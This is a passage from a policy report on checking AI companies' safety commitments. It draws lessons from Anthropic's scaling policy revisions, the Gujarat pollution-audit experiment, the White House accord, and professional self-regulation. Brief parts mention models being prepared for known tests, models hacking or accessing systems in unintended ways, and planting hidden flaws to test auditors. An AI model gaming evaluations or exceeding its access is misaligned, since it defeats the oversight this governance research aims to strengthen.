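| Strictness compared with the hazard | 2.0: AI research threshold<br>2.1: threshold for state weapons programmes<br>3.0: sabotage threshold; effort to match rivals' better safeguards | 2.0: replication only a checkpoint; wider competitor clause<br>2.2: more insiders outside the security standard<br>3.0: no pause commitment; security against states only a recommendation<br>3.4: narrower AI research threshold | 3.1: meaning of a doubled pace; freedom to pause voluntarily |
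| Checks on compliance | 3.0: Risk Reports; some mandatory outside review<br>3.2: trust's power to request reviews<br>3.4: disclosure of all redactions | 2.0: fewer fixed test methods<br>3.4: fewer staff with guaranteed access to full reports | 3.4: option to divide a report among outside reviewers |
| Delay between a new hazard and a new duty | 3.0: regular reassessment in Risk Reports | 2.0: six months between tests instead of three<br>2.1: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | None |

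As with Zhu's count of changes, the number of entries in each column does not measure how much protection was lost. Some changes belong in more than one column. For example, version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has been easier to reach in one respect, because harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but harder in another, because the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

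Most of the serious weakening concerns what Anthropic must do when a model becomes dangerous, and most of the strengthening concerns what it must disclose. Disclosure protects people only if it is informative and someone can use it to change the company's decisions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

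The AI research threshold also gives a rough idea of how long a company might take to recognise a hazard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of the required doubling. He also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. If the models had crossed it by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it.

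## Who checks compliance and who pays the checker

METR's reviews gave outsiders a second opinion on claims they could not check themselves, but Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only in limited circumstances. Other industries have relied on outside auditors for much longer. An experiment with factories in India provides the strongest evidence on whether such auditors tell the truth. It changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the auditor's work.

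### How a paying client influences an audit

In most audit markets, the firm under inspection hires the inspector. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they did not know of a single market that worked differently. The firm can then influence the result at every stage, even if nobody offers a bribe:

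1. The firm asks several auditors for quotes. It may choose one with a reputation for leniency, or one whose price is too low to pay for proper tests.
2. The two sides agree what the auditor will examine, and the firm can leave out its weakest areas.
3. The firm knows when the auditor will visit and can prepare for that day.
4. The auditor writes the report, knowing that an unhappy client may argue, delay payment or refuse to pay.
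5. The firm decides whether to hire the same auditor again, and other firms hear how strict that auditor was.

Suppose an auditor inspects 20 warehouses, earns a profit of $10,000 a year from each, and finds broken sprinklers in one. If reporting them would lose it that client for four years, an honest report costs it $40,000. A false report has a 1% chance of being discovered, which would lose the auditor all its clients for four years, or $800,000. The expected cost of lying is $8,000. Lying is less profitable than honesty once the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. If the warehouse has no say in who audits it next year, an honest report doesn't cost the auditor any business.

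Credit ratings provide some evidence that this pressure is real. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### The audit system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced environmental audits because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

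The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and it could close plants that filed no report.

Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some said a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a cursory review.

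### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not dismiss its auditor.
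- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

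The researchers scored each auditor's accuracy by comparing the auditor's readings with the back-checks. They divided each difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary, so that they could average the results across pollutants measured in different units.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. These visits did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with the pollution coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

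### The effect on false reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. If plants had cut their pollution just enough to comply, the back-checks would have found the same cluster. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up readings.

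The 59% figure may not apply exactly to every plant in the old system, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system when choosing which to check. But this cannot explain why two sets of measurements from the same plants differed so much.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while back-checks found 14% of plants in that range.

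Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the reformed rules. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

### The effect on pollution

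About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear fall in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

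The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because accurate reports put them at greater risk of a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

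A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes a second part of the project that supports this explanation. Recently retired officials roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

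The researchers estimated that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they called these figures "far from definitive".

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the higher fixed fee, the central pool and the back-checks, because all four began together at the same plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose whom to hire, auditors would have had a reason to seem lenient even with back-checks. Random assignment would not have helped if the fee was too low to pay for the tests.

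The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some indication of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but when the bonus began it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else might have changed at the same time.

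Under the old system, plants already had to change auditors after three years, and dishonest auditors could lose their certificates. Neither safeguard prevented widespread false reporting. A plant could still choose a lenient replacement, and an auditor had little reason to fear discovery when nobody repeated the measurements.

The results may not last or apply everywhere. The experiment ran for only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group filed no report, so even an honest auditor could not inform the regulator about them. Still, the experiment may help explain why compulsory certification had no detectable average effect on the chemical industry's emissions or accidents. If members chose their own certifiers, the certifiers may have had similar reasons to go easy on them.

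### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, are not among the six.

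The companies seem to have written at least part of the accord themselves. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the leaders had drafted a list of principles. The two-page text contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones:

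1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
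4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the four commitments gives one company a role in checking another. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. By contrast, when the nuclear operators' institute inspects a company, its team includes staff from other companies.

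The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
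| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last of these is weaker than the others. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

### What the signatories left open

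A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. As of 6 December 2026, the commitments were still voluntary and the signatories had not set a date by which auditors must finish, as Stan points out. A company could therefore release several models before its first audit ends.

The companies have agreed to "hire" their auditors, so each will presumably choose and pay its own, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them. Her criticism is still fair, because two companies could both claim to have met the commitment after audits of very different quality.

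The standard is also unclear. The companies have a month after the hiring deadline to put their minimum internal standards in place. An auditor could use that time to learn how a company works and point out missing controls, but the company could also use the auditor's early findings to set standards it already meets. Even an honest audit against those standards could reveal little about safety, much as a factory could comply with an exposure limit too high to protect its workers.

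The four commitments do not specify what an auditor may see, what the company must publish or what happens if it fails. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but nobody has to send the report to a regulator, and the company doesn't have to delay a release. In Gujarat, by contrast, the audit report went to a regulator that could shut the plant down.

Some of these gaps may close. A two-page agreement had little room to specify a whole audit, and the accord allows for its measures eventually becoming law. The companies could also settle many of the details in their contracts with auditors. Publishing those contracts, or at least the terms on scope, access and payment, would give outsiders a reason to trust the results.

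### Proposals for auditing AI companies

An auditor's access determines what they can discover. An auditor who can use only the public version of a model can test whether its filters block dangerous requests. Access to an unfiltered version lets the auditor measure what the model itself can do. Internal documents, computer logs and interviews let the auditor check whether the company ran its own tests properly and followed its safety framework. Access to the model's weights and training data allows a deeper search for hidden behaviour. An auditor with access only to the public and unfiltered versions could not confirm that a company protects its weights from theft or safely manages models that it uses only internally.

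Evaluators have proposed some minimum conditions for their own work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 proposal covers access to models, recusal for conflicts of interest, and pay that depends on results. Banning such pay would stop a company from openly buying a favourable report, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of getting more work.

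Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, transparent methods and independent quality review. They would disclose their commercial ties before starting and need enough evidence to support their conclusions. Their reports would state what they examined, what they left out and any important findings. Desai also questions whether a firm can be objective about controls it helped design. These measures would make a poor audit easier to recognise, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

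She also describes a new service from the accounting body AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent tests suit products that change quickly, but testing an agent is much narrower than auditing everything a developer promises in its safety framework.

Congress could make outside checks compulsory. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill dated June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers could complement auditors, because employees may know about evidence the company kept out of the audit.

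The following table compares the main arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | Possible penalties, but the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central pool, with an accuracy bonus in the second year | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Possible penalties, based on more accurate reports |
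| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Not specified | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, as Dave and colleagues describe them | Not specified, but with a condition on recusal | Not specified, but with a condition on pay that depends on results | Not specified | Not specified |
| Desai's recommendations | The company, in her examples | The company, in her examples | An independent quality reviewer | The company considers more tests, fixes or limits on release |

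Desai's quality reviewer comes closest to a back-check but might work quite differently. A reviewer who only reads an auditor's files, as accountants do in peer review, may not notice that a plausible result is false. For the back-checks, the engineering colleges took their own samples.

### Adapting the Gujarat design

In a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, AI companies would pay into a common fund. A regulator or other outside body would assign an auditor to each company and pay the auditors from the fund. That body would also need the power to penalise a company that failed its audit, or to pass the report to someone who had that power.

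Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful, because it could take months to understand how a large AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, where the auditor must first learn the client's books. An AI developer's auditor could serve a fixed term of perhaps three years. The company could not dismiss the auditor during that term and would have no say in choosing the next one.

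Back-checks would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators often have no agreed way to measure a risk, so two honest evaluators might reach different conclusions. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was so close to the threshold that a small change in method could have reversed the conclusion. Companies would also have to keep a copy of the exact model the first evaluator tested so that the second could repeat the work.

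One solution would be to plant problems for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the outside body could have a hidden flaw put in a test copy of a model, or a suspicious gap put in a set of logs. It would then know what there was to find and could pay auditors for finding it. This would work only if auditors could not tell the planted problems from real ones.

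Companies might also prepare their models for tests they know about. Gujarat's plants knew when auditors would visit, so they could similarly run their pollution controls more carefully on those days. Keeping some test questions secret should help, but may not always. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market for AI models, moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The simulation can suggest ideas, but it isn't evidence about real companies, and user satisfaction is not the same as safety.

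### Scarce auditors and company secrets

There may be too few qualified people to run such a system. Desai says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while professional auditors know how to assess governance and evidence. A competent AI audit team needs both backgrounds. She also warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers.

A shortage of auditors would weaken the Gujarat design in particular. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier AI company, random assignment changes little, and it may be hard to find someone independent to check their work. Duflo and colleagues note that recent US history suggests even very concentrated audit markets need regulatory oversight to stay reliable, although an auditor with few competitors might have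 a valuable reputation for honesty to protect.

Still, the number of auditors depends partly on the terms of the work. More auditors volunteered for the reformed system in Gujarat than it had places for, probably because it paid well. A central fund that guaranteed evaluators several years of income could encourage them to train more staff without having to please the companies they assess. Until more staff are trained, it might make sense to audit only the companies with the most capable models.

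Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. An auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights could accidentally help a thief, and one who works for several developers might carry commercial secrets between them. Auditors could reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and computers, taking no copies and accepting security checks. They could also agree not to work for a rival for a fixed period, although that would worsen the shortage of auditors.

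An audit can work without the company publishing everything the auditor finds. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and this was enough to change the behaviour of plants that feared a severe penalty. An AI auditor could similarly publish its conclusions and the limits of its access while giving the sensitive evidence only to a regulator. If the full report goes only to the company's board, the only people who learn about a failure will be those who would lose money by delaying a model to fix it.

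## When professions judge their own members

Doctors, accountants and dentists have long judged members of their own professions. They start with knowledge that an outside auditor might need months to acquire, but they may also sympathise with the person they are judging.

### How a self-regulating profession works

A self-regulating profession controls who can enter it, usually through exams and a licence or register. It also writes a code of conduct, investigates complaints and disciplines members who break the code. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) estimate that about 30 million American workers, a fifth of the total, need a licence from a state board. State legislatures create these boards, so they are not purely private, but practitioners usually control them. Only Rhode Island has a medical board that medical professionals do not dominate.

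Licensing gives a profession a much stronger sanction than the chemical industry's association had. A chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can no longer legally practise in the state that issued it. The question is whether doctors will use it against one another.

The main argument for letting professions judge their own members is expertise. A surgeon can tell better than a layperson whether a patient died because of carelessness or bad luck. Professionals may also hear about a colleague's mistakes before any patient complains, and they may take pride in their profession's standards. Some political scientists therefore expect professional regulators to enforce rules strictly if politicians leave them alone.

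The main argument against letting professions judge their own members is that people who share the accused's training and worries may be too lenient. Allensworth and Gallagher add that board members are usually busy volunteers with little training in how to judge a case. A jury receives instructions on the law, while a board may have little guidance beyond a broad duty to protect public health, safety and welfare. Controlling who can enter the profession creates a different temptation, since fewer competitors can mean higher fees. A profession can therefore be strict with outsiders who want to compete and lenient with its own members.

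### The Shipman Inquiry and the General Medical Council

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered hundreds of his patients. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines British doctors, removed him from its register only after a court convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000.

Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Shipman case, devoted her fifth report to how the profession had regulated itself, and it had little to do with Shipman's own activities (Public Finance, *Physicians regulatory body, heal thyself*, 2004). Smith found that the GMC had failed in its main purpose of protecting patients and had "to a very significant degree, acted in the interests of doctors", according to The Independent's *Shipman inquiry damns doctors' watchdog*. The GMC had consistently put fairness to the doctor ahead of protecting patients wherever its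 procedures left room for discretion.

The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* reports that Smith also said doctors were still unwilling to report one another. This undermines the argument from expertise, because colleagues' knowledge protects patients only if they report what they know. The GMC replied in *Building on the GMC's achievements* that it needed to change its processes further. It also argued that better death certification and tighter control of drugs would help to stop another Shipman. That is fair, since a disciplinary body that waits for complaints can't easily detect a doctor who murders in secret.

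Three changes followed:

- **Lay membership.** People from outside the profession now hold half the seats on the GMC's council. Doctors used to elect council members, but the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, now appoints them.
- **Separate adjudication.** The GMC still investigates complaints. One medical and one lay examiner must agree on what to do next, and they send serious cases to a separate tribunal service. A panel usually consists of a doctor, a layperson and a legally qualified chair. It follows detailed public guidance, and an oversight body can appeal if a sanction seems too lenient. The GMC still funds the tribunal service.
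- **Revalidation.** Since December 2012, doctors have had to show that they are fit to practise, normally every five years. This covers doctors about whom nobody has complained. However, it relies heavily on appraisals, which Smith had considered insufficient without a test of knowledge.

Allensworth and Gallagher compared the reformed British system with Tennessee's doctor-dominated board. They read five years of Tennessee cases and two years of British ones, and counted a sanction as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily.

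| Measure | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sanctions, all cases | 56% of 264 | 88% of 218 |
| Severe sanctions, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Severe sanctions, fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Complaints in 2018 | 1 per 7 doctors | About 1 per 30 doctors |
| Serious penalties in 2018 | 1 per 535 doctors | 1 per 1,300 doctors |

Allensworth and Gallagher conclude that the British system protects the public better. The difference for sexual misconduct is troubling because in a third of the Tennessee cases the doctor kept practising. But British examiners deal with minor cases before they reach a tribunal, which would raise the tribunals' share of severe sanctions even if the panels were no stricter. Tennessee also penalised a larger share of its doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that the state has more misconduct to punish, partly because American doctors can profit from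 selling prescriptions, but they could not measure this.

The comparison also cannot show what the reforms achieved, which would require similar figures for the GMC before and after them. Stricter discipline has drawbacks too. *Transforming the culture of healthcare* (Tomlinson, 2014) discusses a think tank's report that strongly criticised the GMC's treatment of doctors. Doctors who fear the process may be even less willing to report a colleague.

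### Which medical boards discipline more doctors

American medical boards differ in size, staffing and independence, so researchers can study whether these features affect discipline. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, collected data on 65 boards for 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. They examined whether a board disciplined more doctors after one of its features changed, compared with boards where that feature stayed the same. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as a tradition of strictness.

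Boards took about seven disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors on average. For a state with 10,000 doctors, that is about 70 actions, and Law and Hansen's estimates imply the following changes:

| Change to the board | Extra actions per year |
|---|---|
| It can decide cases without consulting other parts of the state government | About 17 |
| It gains ten members | About 11 |
| It gains ten full-time staff | About 3 |
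| It has a larger share of members who are not doctors | No significant effect |

Doctors disciplined one another more often when state officials had less control over these boards, which were independent of the state government but not of the medical profession. Law and Hansen suggest that malpractice lawsuits and public criticism had by then given the profession its own reasons to be strict. Boards had disciplined only about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s, when they faced far less scrutiny.

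The estimated effect of independence relies on the few boards whose status changed, although Law and Hansen checked that the boards' features did not predict earlier rates of discipline. More disciplinary actions do not necessarily mean better protection. In the main estimates, independent boards restricted more licences but did not remove significantly more.

The result for outside members is of little use for judging the British reforms, because no American board in the study had a majority of outsiders, and on most boards they held between 10% and 30% of the seats. Law and Hansen believed that boards usually needed near-unanimity, which would have given even a small minority some influence. An earlier study, covering 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more outside participation disciplined more doctors, but it did not control for permanent differences between states. The safest conclusion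 is that adding one or two lay members to a board has no reliable effect, while the effect of a lay majority is unknown.

### Accountants reviewing accountants

Accounting allows a more direct comparison, because Congress replaced the profession's self-regulation with a public inspector. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set up peer reviews in the 1970s, after a series of scandals. Every three years, other accountants reviewed each firm that audited public companies. They interviewed staff, checked a sample of files and published an opinion on the firm's quality controls.

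An accounting firm under peer review usually chose the firm that reviewed it. Two firms could not review each other, but critics still described the arrangement as mutual back-scratching. In December 2001, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron. The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw peer review, voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself (*Annual Report*, 2002).

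The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board hires its own inspectors and is funded by fees on public companies, so audit firms can't choose their inspectors or withdraw the board's funding. LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (2016) notes that people often describe the change from peer review to PCAOB inspection as trading expertise for independence.

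The old system of peer review among audit firms had more value than its critics suggested. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 peer reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many public companies hired or dismissed each audit firm in the following year. Firms with clean opinions gained 3.5% more clients on average, while firms with one of the two worst opinions lost 6.8%. This pattern did not appear in the year before the reviews, which suggests clients were responding to new information. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have had clients whom the government accused of issuing misleading accounts.

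But only 41 of the 1,001 firms received one of the two worst opinions, and Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen. Reviewers were also more lenient toward firms that did not compete with them, so a firm could improve its chances of a good opinion by choosing a reviewer from another city. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found signs that firms did this. Of 26 firms that received one of the two worst opinions, 18 then changed their reviewer, compared with about a third of other firms.

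Lennox and Pittman then studied 545 PCAOB inspection reports and found no significant effect on which audit firms companies hired. The reason seems to be that the reports left out information that peer reviews had included. Peer reviewers gave an overall opinion and disclosed weaknesses in a firm's quality controls. The PCAOB gives no overall rating, and the law requires it to keep criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public knew less about audit firms under PCAOB inspections than under peer review.

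The inspections were not necessarily worse. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared PCAOB and peer review reports with signs of poor auditing, such as companies later having to correct their accounts. It found that PCAOB reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer reviews did. This result conflicts with Hilary and Lennox's finding on misleading accounts, perhaps because the two studies measured quality differently.

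Neither set of results settles whether the new system made audits better. Clients' reactions show only whether a report gave them useful information, and a firm could still improve in response to confidential criticism. Still, it seems possible to have both an independent inspector and an informative report. The PCAOB could publish an overall rating without letting firms choose their inspectors, although it could publish more about quality controls only if Congress changed the law.

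A public inspector can also drift toward convenience. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the PCAOB's board, replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget after President Trump returned to office. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. The firms had been improving, but if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The commentary suggests that oversight may have become lax, but notes that this is speculative because the process is secret. Tracking how many companies later correct their accounts would help show whether audits improved or inspections weakened.

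### North Carolina's dentists and active supervision

A case about teeth whitening shows how a profession can use its powers to protect its income. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, including six practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about low prices rather than harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the new businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

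The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, accused the board of illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency. US states can deliberately restrict competition, for example by requiring licences, without breaking federal competition law.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if it carries out a clear state policy under active state supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must be able to veto or change it. Having this power but never using it is not enough. The supervisor also cannot compete in the same market.

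The dissenting justices thought the board's status as a state agency should have settled the matter. They also warned that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners control a board. A state can avoid the problem by giving control to people who do not practise the occupation, but it then loses some expertise.

The ruling can stop dentists who regulate their own profession from excluding competitors, but it offers no remedy when they let a dangerous colleague keep practising, because leniency does not restrict competition.

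Its definition of supervision could still be a model if Congress lets AI companies agree on safeguards or delays. An official with no stake in the companies would have to judge whether each agreement protects the public, not just receive a copy.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI researchers do not need a licence, so no professional body can stop them from working. A researcher who approves a dangerous model may face no penalty, and one who loses a job over it can join a rival. The main sanction is dismissal by the employer, which may want the model released. A doctor can refuse a manager's unsafe order by pointing out that she could lose her licence for obeying. An AI researcher has no similar defence and may be fired for refusing.

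Internal safety officers are the closest equivalent to professionals who judge their colleagues. Anthropic's October 2024 policy put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy and of deciding with the chief executive whether to release a model. Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A founder understands the models and can get the company's attention, but he also has a large financial stake in its success.

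The British reforms suggest a way to keep the expertise while reducing this conflict. The officer could investigate a suspected breach and present the evidence to a panel where outsiders hold most of the votes. Law and Hansen's results also suggest that the officer needs enough staff, though evidence about doctors may not apply to AI companies.

Board committees can have the formal power to overrule managers. In September 2024 OpenAI gave an independent board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns, and the White House accord also calls for a committee of independent directors. But directors may find it hard to use their powers when employees and investors support the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.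 This shows that the legal power to remove an executive may not be enough, though it was not a direct test of a safety committee because the board had not accused him of breaking a safety rule.

Staff who report breaches can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, but they need protection from the people they accuse. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation and a way to send complaints about the officer to the board. This is better than sending those complaints to the officer, but the officer and the board are both part of the company.

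Companies can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. It dropped this condition after journalists revealed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

California has given whistleblowers at large AI developers some legal protection since January 2026. The developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and tell the person who reports one what is being done about it. They also cannot punish employees for telling the authorities about a serious danger to the public, but this protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team, who might be the first to notice that someone has switched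 off a filter, would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

Governments could license the people who approve dangerous models. This would give safety staff a professional duty that their employer could not cancel, which they could cite when refusing an unsafe order. But a licensing body would need to define competent practice in a field where experts still disagree about how to measure the risks. If employees of the leading companies controlled that body, they could write entry requirements that kept out newcomers and independent critics.

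## When a regulator can refuse or replace the code

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, no regulator could refuse the change. Co-regulation gives regulators that power. Australian regulators have rejected industry codes for online services and telecoms, and a US federal regulator has repeatedly ordered changes to the electricity industry's rules on protecting power plants from the cold.

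### From request to replacement

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives industry the first chance to write the rules on harmful online material. As eSafety, the office of the country's eSafety Commissioner, describes it, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Request.** The Commissioner asks trade associations to write a code for their part of the industry. She must do this before she can write any rules herself.
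2. **Industry draft.** The associations write the text. Those behind a recent set of codes represent companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.
3. **Consultation.** The drafters invite public comments, and the Commissioner's office tells them what it thinks is missing.
4. **Statutory test.** The Commissioner decides whether the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" for matters of substantial relevance to the community.
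5. **Registration or refusal.** If the code passes, she can register it, which makes it enforceable.
6. **Enforcement.** Her office investigates complaints and can seek injunctions or fines of up to A$49.5 million.
7. **Replacement.** If the code fails the test, she can write a binding standard instead.

Parliament can cancel a standard written by the Commissioner, but not a registered code drafted by the regulated companies. The Commissioner has a reason to accept a code that is barely good enough, because a standard means more work for her office and Parliament might cancel it.

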